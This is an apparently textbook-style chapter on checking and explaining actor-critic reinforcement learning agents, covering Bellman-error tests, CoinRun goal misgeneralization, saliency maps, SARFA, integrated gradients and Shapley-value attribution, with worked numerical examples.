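One way to check a critic with little compute is to see whether its TD errors on recorded trips are close to zero. The Bellman error is the TD error averaged over everything that can happen next, which equals the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If it is zero for every state and action, the critic is exact. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bellman error is a poor guide to the critic's accuracy when it is small but not zero, or when some states are missing from the data.

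Write Δ for the value error, the critic's estimate minus the true Q-value. The Bellman error is then

ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γE[ Δ(s′,a′) ]

so errors of the same sign in successive states largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a critic whose values are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. A critic whose values are each 1 too high or 1 too low at random also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. In general, an average of 1 at this discount factor allows an average value error of anything from about 0.5 to 100.

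Missing data weakens the test further. Suppose a recorder in the vehicle always switches off before the last stretch of the road, and the critic values that stretch at 8 instead of 9. The critic can then value the middle stretch at −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 and the road at −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. Every recorded step on the road satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, but the road now appears worse than the bridge.

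Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in five simulated robot tasks. They fitted Q-functions to a fully trained TD3 policy by different methods, including one that minimises the Bellman error directly and one that repeatedly fits the Q-function to a target held fixed for a while, as ordinary critic training does. They also varied the data, using runs of the policy itself and of increasingly noisy versions of it. The results for the Humanoid robot are below, with value errors given as a fraction of the average true value.

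| Method and data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation, the policy's own trips | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Direct minimisation, noisiest trips | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fixed targets, the policy's own trips | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fixed targets, noisiest trips | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Direct minimisation reached its lowest Bellman error on the data where its value error was ten times as high as before. However, among Q-functions trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own trips, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error, probably because those Q-functions had similar biases. The Bellman error may therefore be useful for comparing two versions of one critic, but it can't establish that either is accurate.

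These tasks were deterministic, so each TD error equalled the Bellman error. When outcomes vary, as on the bridge, even an exact critic has large TD errors on individual trips, so a large TD error doesn't prove that the critic is inaccurate.

### When the actor and critic disagree

The best-known test of agreement uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

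To find out what the critic had learned, they compared its output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The critic was therefore inaccurate once the coin could be anywhere, because its output barely depended on the coin, which was the only source of reward. A saliency map of the critic also highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

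So far, the actor and the critic might have learned the same wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Since ordinary steps give no reward, the estimated value of a move is the discounted value of the position it leads to, so an actor that followed the critic would stay at the wall or return to it. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

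Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. An analyst with access only to the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. The actor and critic disagreed even though they shared a convolutional network that made up most of their layers.

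The experiment doesn't show that the actor and critic disagreed on ordinary levels. On those levels, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were always in the same place, so running right reached all three. It isn't surprising that a PPO actor can disagree with its critic, since the critic only supplies a baseline for the returns. The actor's updates are also noisy. With the roughly 2,000 samples per update common in practice, Ilyas and colleagues sometimes found no correlation, or even a negative one, between the estimated policy gradient and the true gradient.

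### What separate networks encode

The actor and critic may also differ because choosing an action and predicting a return require different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, earns more for correct decisions, and has to stop if it accepts a defective one. The best actor needs only the condition of the current part. An exact critic for that actor needs the number of parts left, but not the current part's condition, because the actor will decide correctly either way. If an actor had only the critic's ideal features, it couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones, and its best option would be to reject everything.

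Garcin and colleagues tested whether trained networks specialise in this way. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on the 16 games of Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun. The actor and critic either shared one network below their outputs or had separate networks. At the end of training, they used 4,096 time steps to estimate the mutual information between the networks' internal features and various quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the estimates for PPO changed when the networks were separate rather than shared.

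| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features became more informative about actions and less specific to particular levels, while the critic's features did the opposite. This is a problem for anyone who uses the critic's features to explain what the actor responds to. For example, a separate critic might encode the level number because levels offer different amounts of reward, even if the actor ignores the level number.

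In the table, the separate actor carried 37% more information about returns than the shared network, although it wasn't trained to predict them. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the trajectories the agent collects. The critic influences the actor's updates through the advantage, which seems to steer the agent towards observations that contain more information about returns. The actor extracts about the same share of that information as the shared network does (90.1% against 89.3%), but its observations contain more of it. The actor therefore still depends on its critic when the two networks are separate.

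Features in a shared network are harder to interpret, because a feature that predicts return may serve only the critic. Garcin and colleagues argue that one compact representation will generally not be optimal for both the actor and the critic. In their tests, separate networks outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. But mutual information measures what could be extracted from the features, not what the outputs use. Finding out whether the actor uses a feature requires changing the feature and checking whether the action probabilities change. The study also covered only algorithms that learn from trajectories collected by the current policy, so its percentages may not carry over to SAC or TD3.

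### Checking a critic before using it

The following procedure tests accuracy, ranking and agreement separately. It needs the actor and the critic, and from the third step on it also needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state.

1. **Match the definitions.** Find out which discount factor, reward scaling, clipping, shaping and entropy bonus the critic was trained with, and calculate returns in the same way. Use the same exploration noise as well, or record its absence as a possible cause of any mismatch. Otherwise a perfectly good critic may appear to fail.

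2. **Compare predictions with returns on fresh rollouts.** Run the frozen agent for new episodes, record the critic's prediction at each step, and compare it with the discounted return from that step on. If the critic has an output for each reward component, do this for every output. Episodes cut off by a time limit need care: at γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 steps for the weight on later rewards to fall below 1%.

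3. **Force the alternative action.** Start the simulator in the state to be explained, make the agent take the other action once, and let the actor continue from there. Average the returns over many repeats, do the same for the action the agent prefers, and check whether the critic has the order and the gap right. Use enough repeats to bring the standard error well below the gap. For continuous actions, try slightly higher and lower values and compare the change in return with the slope of Q.

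4. **Compare the actor with the critic.** In many states, check whether the action with the highest probability also has the highest Q-value. Sampled actions are a poor guide, since a stochastic policy sometimes takes its less likely action. If the critic gives only V, simulate each action for one step and compare the averages of r + γV(s′).

5. **Repeat under shifted conditions.** Separate things that always occurred together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the wall. If the road was always on the left of the junction, put it on the right.

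When new rollouts are impossible, the second step has to use recorded trajectories that were held out from the critic's training. *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) runs this test on data from three simulated robots. It assigns 80% of complete trajectories to training and measures the critic's error against discounted returns on the rest, over 100 different splits. Dividing a trajectory between the training and test sets would leak information about the test returns into training, because neighbouring steps share most of their future rewards. Recorded returns also reflect the policy that generated them, which may not be the actor under study.

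*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and tries to correct the critic's predictions. It groups states, or state-action pairs, by their predicted value and learns to map each prediction to a better estimate. This helps with accuracy but not necessarily with ranking. A critic that gives both routes at the junction a value of 5.234 is perfectly calibrated over the policy's own trips, since that is the average return, but its values don't show which route is better. And if a critic rates the bridge at 5.20 and the road at 5.19, any correction that maps higher predictions to higher values still ranks the bridge above the road.

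If a critic's values are inaccurate but rank the routes correctly, they can still support the claim that the road is better than the bridge, as long as the explanation leaves out the numbers. If the values are accurate and rank the routes correctly but the actor disagrees with them, they can show that the agent made a mistake, but not why.

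## Saliency maps of the actor and the critic

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects a chosen output of the network. When an agent plays from video frames, an analyst can draw two maps of each frame, one for the actor and one for the critic. Bright pixels on the actor's map affect the choice of action, while bright pixels on the critic's map affect the predicted return.

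### Why an actor's gradients can vanish

The simplest map uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. If a slight change in a pixel's brightness would change V a lot, that pixel is bright on the critic's map. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

For the actor, it matters where the backward pass starts. An actor with discrete actions first computes a score for each action, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its logit. At the junction, the difference between the two logits is z, the log-odds of taking the road, and the gradient for a pixel with brightness x is

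∂π(road)/∂x = π(road) × π(bridge) × ∂z/∂x

Suppose the camera can see a warning sign at the bridge, and ∂z/∂x is 2 for one of the sign's pixels. If the vehicle takes the road with probability 0.6, the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixel is 0.48. At a probability of 0.998, the gradient is only 0.004, even though the pixel affects the logits as much as before. V doesn't pass through a softmax, so the critic's gradients don't shrink when the actor becomes nearly deterministic.

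This may explain a result in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), for which Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro trained A3C agents on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. The critic's gradients were visible around the ball in Breakout and around the fish in Seaquest. The actor's gradients were too small to see in either game, and for Breakout they were multiplied by 250 to make them visible. The paper gives no reason for the difference. If the gradients were of the action probabilities, a nearly deterministic actor would produce it. With two actions, a factor of 250 corresponds to a probability of about 0.996. The difference in units may also contribute, since V is in units of reward and a probability is not.

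So a dark gradient map is no evidence that the actor ignores the picture. The warning sign might have raised the road's probability from 0.6 to 0.998, and the gradient would still be close to zero. Starting the backward pass at the logits avoids softmax saturation, but the gradient still describes only the effect of tiny changes, not what would happen if the sign were missing.

### Blurring one patch at a time

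To measure the effect of losing information, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred part of the frame and recorded how the network's outputs changed. Their method has five steps:

1. Blur the whole frame I to get a second frame, A.
2. Choose a pixel and build a mask M that is strongest there and fades out over the surrounding pixels.
3. Mix the two frames pixel by pixel, I′ = I(1 − M) + AM, so that only the area around the chosen pixel is blurred.
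4. Run the network on I and on I′. The actor's saliency at that pixel is ½‖z(I) − z(I′)‖², where z now stands for the list of all the logits. The critic's is ½(V(I) − V(I′))².
5. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the result to the size of the frame.

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. But the size of a change in the logits can be misleading. Suppose the logits at the junction are 0.405 for the road and 0 for the bridge, so the probability of taking the road is 0.6. If blurring the sky raises both logits by 1, the actor's saliency there is ½(1 + 1) = 1, although the probabilities stay the same. If blurring the warning sign lowers the road's logit to −0.405, the vehicle now favours the bridge, but the saliency is only 0.33, so the sky would be about three times as bright as the sign.

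Squaring also removes the direction of the change, so a bright patch on the critic's map could be raising V or lowering it. Brightness is not comparable between the two maps either, because multiplying all rewards by 10 would make an exact critic's map 100 times as bright without changing the agent's best policy.

### What the two maps revealed

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to A3C agents whose actor and critic shared every layer except the last. The two maps still generally highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, the actor's map came to centre on the ball and the paddle, while the critic's highlighted the corner of the brick wall where the agent could tunnel through and score many points. In Space Invaders, an alien became bright on the actor's map while the agent was aiming, and on the critic's map when the agent fired.

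The maps also suggested why some agents played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents had maps that highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero rather than a penalty, which could explain the poor play.

Other readings went further than the evidence. In Pong, the map often highlighted the agent's paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to its opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the network had a memory of earlier ones, so it may have tracked the ball without relying on every frame. Testing the agent against a different opponent would have checked for overfitting more directly.

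They got stronger evidence from an experiment in which they knew what the agents relied on. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to show which action an expert agent was most likely to take, and trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents received random hints, so they had to use the rest of the picture. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by how they played, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

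Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each type playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who picked the sounder agent rose from 11 to 18. All the students saw the plain videos first, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the gain could have come from a second viewing. The task was also unusually easy for a saliency map, because the hints were in a fixed place and had nothing to do with the game.

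### Maps for a single action

A saliency map of all the logits, or of V, doesn't explain why the agent chose one particular action. Iyer and colleagues had earlier measured how much the chosen action's Q-value drops when the analyst removes an object. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) point out that this measure highlights anything that makes the whole situation better or worse. In chess, removing a queen changes the value of nearly every move, so the measure highlights the queen even if it has nothing to do with the chosen move.

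Their alternative is SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. Let â be the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the state after the analyst has removed or blurred a feature. A softmax over the Q-values gives the chosen action's share:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The specific effect on the chosen action is Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â). SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining Q-values, and measures how much their distribution has changed between s and s′. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity K:

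K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A feature scores highly only if removing it lowers the agent's rating of the chosen action and leaves the relative ratings of the other actions roughly unchanged. We can try this at the junction, where the road is valued at 5.39, the bridge at 5 and the drive to the pier at 2.34, by masking one object at a time.

| Masked object | Effect on the Q-values | Drop in Q(road) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
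|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gauge | All three fall by 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Road clear" sign | The road falls by 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| "No ferry today" notice | The pier rises to 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The fuel gauge has no bearing on which route is best, and SARFA gives it a score of zero, although ranking features by the drop in Q(road) would put it first. The ferry notice would score 0.46 if K were 1, but SARFA lowers its score because masking the notice changes how the pier compares with the bridge. It does so even though the notice explains why the agent prefers the road to the pier.

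SARFA's scores also depend on the units of the reward. If all the Q-values were ten times as large, the score of the "road clear" sign would rise from 0.39 to 0.99. An analyst can avoid this by replacing the Q-values with the actor's logits, which makes Δp the actual change in the probability of the chosen action. PPO and A3C agents need a substitute of this kind anyway because they lack Q-values.

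Puri and colleagues tested the maps with forty chess players, who each tried to solve fifteen puzzles with or without a map explaining the correct move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players who saw either of the older maps solved fewer puzzles than players who saw no map. The paper's text says the maps made with Iyer and colleagues' method were marginally better than none, which contradicts its figures. SARFA's maps helped people find good moves, but this doesn't establish that the program relied on the highlighted pieces, since a map drawn by a chess teacher might have helped just as much. Also, the program was Stockfish, a search-based chess engine without an actor or a critic in the sense used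 here.

Puri and colleagues mention further limits of their method. It works by removing features, so it can't show that an empty square was important. Removing a piece may create a position that could never occur in play. And because the method removes features one at a time, it can miss those that matter only in combination.

### Separate streams and attention masks

Researchers can draw separate saliency maps for V and the advantage in a duelling network, even though the agent has no actor. The network's last layers split into two streams, one for the state value and one for the advantages, and the network adds their outputs to get Q-values. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the design, reported that in the driving game Enduro the value stream responded mainly to the road, while the advantage stream responded only when cars were immediately ahead. This makes sense because the choice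 of action matters most when a collision is near.

Rosynski and colleagues found a similar but weaker contrast. In Breakout, the advantage stream put slightly more emphasis on the paddle, and the value stream on the part of the wall where a breakthrough would bring future rewards. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface for air, one agent never learned to surface, but its value stream still highlighted the oxygen bar. Its critic had apparently learned to associate low oxygen with the end of the game.

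The same maps exposed programming errors. One Seaquest agent was scoring over 3,000 points, which seemed good and would not have revealed a problem by itself, but the gradients in its value stream were strong and chaotic. The researchers looked there and found two bugs: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the code merged the streams.

Another approach is to build the map into the network. An attention mechanism multiplies the features at each image location by a weight and passes the result to the rest of the network. An agent could have separate masks of weights for the actor and the critic, and an analyst could display them directly. But a high weight on a location doesn't mean that its contents affect the action, since later layers may not use them. In his master's thesis, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021)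 trained several actor-critic agents with attention on Atari games. One design played well, but he judged that its attention maps did not explain the agent's actions well enough and replaced it with another.

### A value map tested by editing the network

All the maps so far attribute the network's output to pixels. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead attributes V to features in a hidden layer of a PPO agent that played CoinRun. In this game, V is roughly the agent's estimated chance of reaching the coin.

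They used a method called integrated gradients. If a is the list of activations in the hidden layer and F is the part of the network that turns them into V, the attribution to each activation is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

The integral averages the gradient as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values, which avoids the problem of vanishing gradients. Suppose V rises by 5 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, its gradient is zero, but its average gradient from 0 to 2 is 2.5, so its attribution is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0) and are positive for features that raise V and negative for features that lower it.

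Hilton and colleagues then grouped the hidden layer's channels into a few features, most of which responded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. These features helped explain sudden errors in the critic. At one point V jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

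To test whether the features did what they seemed to do, the researchers edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature. They made a separate edit for enemies moving left and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
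|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is much better evidence than a map alone. The researchers found the features by studying V, but editing them changed the agent's behaviour, so the actor must have been using them too. This was possible because the actor and the critic shared all but the output layer. The edits also show that the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited agent failed far fewer, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

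Some attributions had the wrong sign, such as a buzzsaw that appeared to raise V. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when two things regularly appear together. If V should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same V on ordinary levels, but the second might lead an analyst to conclude that the wall was harmful. The coin and the wall also caused the disagreement between actor and critic described earlier.

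More varied training produced better maps. Two raters found on average 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on only 100 levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. But the agents trained on 100 levels also completed only 62–64% of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on 100,000. The one 100-level model examined closely seemed to use irrelevant background objects to estimate its distance from the end.

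### Changing pixels and changing the game

Researchers rarely run experiments to test explanations based on saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents using saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of the three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to it. The agent went past without collecting it.

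The pellet changes the state of the game, whereas blurring changes only the pixels. At the junction, if an analyst blurs the bridge in the camera image, the real bridge is as safe as before, so the true values of the two routes stay the same. Any change in the outputs shows how the networks react to a blurred picture, which may be unlike anything they saw in training. If the analyst closes the bridge, the image is a normal picture of a closed bridge, and the true values change too. The analyst can then check whether the actor and the critic respond correctly.

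Changing the game may alter more than the analyst intended. For example, moving the vehicle to the other side of the junction to test its response to the sign also changes its distance from the bridge. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend changes that preserve the concept under test. They ran three such case studies on A2C agents, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could set the position of every object.

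In Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted the gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the gap should have stayed salient wherever it was. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and the paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended partly on where the tunnel was. The experiment did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have learned to aim at tunnels where they usually formed.

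**The score in Amidar.** In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Every change reduced the agent's reward to some degree, usually because the agent died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the display mattered, but they gave almost no indication of how the agent used it or which changes would reduce its reward most.

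In ordinary frames of Amidar, distance from the player probably did not make enemies salient, although nearby enemies seemed more salient, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the object-based maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. With the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, closer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the relationship nearly disappeared, and only one of the five correlations was statistically significant.

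Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their own tests are also limited, because a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play. An agent might do badly because the display was unfamiliar, even if it normally made little use of the score.

### How the methods compare

A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five methods on four deep Q-network agents, using 1,000 states from each game. They first replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer affects the decision most directly. The maps depended much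 more on that layer when Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's output instead of all the outputs together.

Next they tested whether the bright pixels were the important ones. They covered the whole frame, then uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with the most salient, and recorded how quickly the output for the chosen action recovered. A higher score means a faster recovery. They measured the Q-value and the advantage separately, because a pixel can affect how good the situation looks without affecting which action is best. The table shows the scores of three methods and of random maps for the Pac-Man agent.

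| Output and type of cover | Black square over each patch | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

With black covers, SARFA was best at finding pixels that affected the advantage, and black squares were best at finding pixels that affected the Q-value. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at highlighted the displayed score, whereas maps from the other methods regularly did. This is plausible, because the score gives some indication of how well the game is going but little indication of which way to turn.

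With random noise as the cover, most of this advantage disappeared, and random maps beat all three methods on the Q-value. When the researchers changed the patches from black to grey, the Q-value score under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but the scores with black covers fell to about the level of random maps. A map made with black squares therefore mainly shows how the agent reacts to black squares. The SARFA results also need some caution because the benchmark's appendix sets K equal to the divergence D rather than 1/(1 + D), which would reward the irrelevant effects that SARFA is supposed to discount.

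These agents had no actor, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about actor maps. But the randomisation test is easy to adapt to an actor and a critic that share layers. If an analyst randomises only the actor's output layer, the actor's map should change a lot, while the critic's should stay the same.

### Which claims a map can support

A perturbation map directly shows only how much covering a given patch in a given way changes an output in a given state. Most claims that people want to make about an agent need more than that. The table uses the warning sign at the bridge as an example.

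| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Blurring the sign changes the actor's logits in this frame. | The actor's map is enough. |
| The sign makes the vehicle more likely to take the road. | The signed change in the road's probability, since the map shows only the size of the change in the logits. |
| The actor doesn't use the sign. | A test that also covers other sources of the same information, such as earlier frames or a second sign. |
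| The vehicle avoids bridges that have warning signs. | Trips past many bridges, with and without signs, in a simulator. |
| The critic's estimate depends on the sign, and so does the vehicle's choice. | Both maps, or an edit to a shared feature followed by a check on behaviour. |

Claims that an agent ignores something are especially easy to get wrong. If there are two warning signs and either one is enough to make the actor choose the road, blurring one at a time has no effect, and both signs stay dark on the map. Blurring both might make the actor choose the bridge instead. Shapley attribution addresses this by averaging over many combinations of inputs.

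## Shapley values for behaviour, value estimates and results

A feature's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The idea comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. In reinforcement learning, the players are usually separate readings, such as wind speed or fuel level, rather than the image patches used in saliency maps.

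Suppose the vehicle at the junction takes the road with probability 0.5 when it has no readings, 0.8 with only the wind reading, 0.6 with only the fuel reading and 0.95 with both. The wind reading raises the probability by 0.3 if it arrives first and by 0.35 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.325. The fuel reading raises it by 0.1 if it arrives first and by 0.15 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. The two values sum to 0.45, the total change from 0.5 to 0.95.

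For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C runs through every set of features without i, and v(C) is the quantity of interest when only the features in C are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

Shapley values solve the problem of the two warning signs. If the agent takes the road with probability 0.6 when it sees neither sign and 0.9 when it sees one or both, each sign gets a Shapley value of 0.15, even though covering only one of them doesn't change the probability.

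The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit among features that meets four conditions, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) adapt to agents in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. The contributions must add up to the total change. Features that always make the same difference must get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference must get none. If a policy is a mixture of two others, each feature's contribution must be the same mixture of its contributions for those two. Beechey and colleagues treat the rule about features that make no difference as a consequence of the other three, but dividing the total equally among all features would satisfy those three and break it. The conditions do not specify which total to divide or what it means for a feature to be missing.

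### Three totals to divide

The framework of Beechey and colleagues, called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), can divide three quantities:

- Behaviour is the probability of an action or, for continuous actions, the policy's mean action. When some features are missing, SVERL averages the policy's output over the states the agent visits that match the known features.
- A prediction is an estimate of the return, such as the critic's V. SVERL averages it in the same way.
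- An outcome is the return the agent would actually get if it couldn't see some features in this state. It acts on the averaged probabilities here and follows its usual policy in all other states.

Missing features change only the estimate when we explain value estimates, but they change what the agent does when we explain results. The vehicle at the junction chooses only once, so we can calculate its expected return from the exact Q-values. If p is the probability of taking the road, the expected return is 5.39p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 0.39p. Each feature's contribution to the return is therefore 0.39 times its contribution to the probability, which gives about 0.127 for wind and 0.049 for fuel. If the two routes had the same expected return, both contributions to the return would be zero, however much the wind affected the choice.

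Conversely, a feature can affect the value estimate without affecting the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of a small grid where going north is always best. The Q-value of going north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper squares, so the average is 8.5 when the agent's position is unknown. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5, although the agent would go north from either row.

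The 2025 paper describes a vehicle that passes two junctions, each with a sign showing an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip. The table compares these cases.

| Feature | Probability of the chosen action | Value estimate | Return obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, in the lower half of the grid | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
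| Arrow at the first junction | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Arrow at the second junction | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

The first arrow makes the vehicle more likely to turn right and lowers the value estimate, because the vehicle sees that arrow only when it is far from its destination. The arrow has no effect on the return.

Attributing only the critic's output can miss the features that matter most. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws, so its value is 0 in every state and every square contributes 0 to the prediction. Yet in one position that Beechey and colleagues examined, the agent loses unless it immediately blocks a line, and the outcome attributions correctly rank the opponent's two marks as most important. Several earlier applications attributed only the value function, so reading their results as explanations of behaviour would be a mistake.

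A contribution to the return can also be negative. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the return. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination too early. They also gave a plausible reason why the taxi's y-coordinate mattered more than its x-coordinate. In the 2025 paper, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions, and that their reasoning had covered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. A plausible explanation of an attribution is therefore weak evidence that the attribution is correct.

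An analyst also cannot measure a feature's overall importance by averaging its contributions over all the states the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always zero for behaviour and predictions. For example, the arrow's −0.25 and +0.25 in the value column cancel.

### What stands in for a missing feature

A network needs a value for every input, so we have to define what it receives when the wind is unknown. Retraining the agent without a wind sensor would produce a different agent. A placeholder such as zero doesn't work either, because the network may treat it as a reading of no wind.

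SVERL uses the conditional method, which fills in the missing features from states that match the known ones. The marginal method, used by the popular software package SHAP, draws the missing values from the agent's states in general, whether or not they fit the known ones.

Suppose a warning light at the bridge is on whenever the wind is strong and off whenever it is calm, and each condition occurs half the time. The vehicle takes the road with probability 0.8 in strong wind and 0.2 in calm weather. To explain a choice in strong wind, the conditional method assigns 0.15 each to wind and light, since each can be inferred from the other. The marginal method also uses the network's outputs for two combinations that never occur, strong wind with the light off and calm weather with the light on. The table shows the marginal method's results for three networks that behave identically on every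 real trip.

| Network | P(road): strong wind, light off | P(road): calm, light on | Marginal: wind | Marginal: light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the light | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Uses only the wind | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Arbitrary outputs in impossible states | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the light appears to make the vehicle less likely to take the road. That number depends on the vehicle's outputs in states it never encountered, where they were not trained to be sensible. Beechey and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional method.

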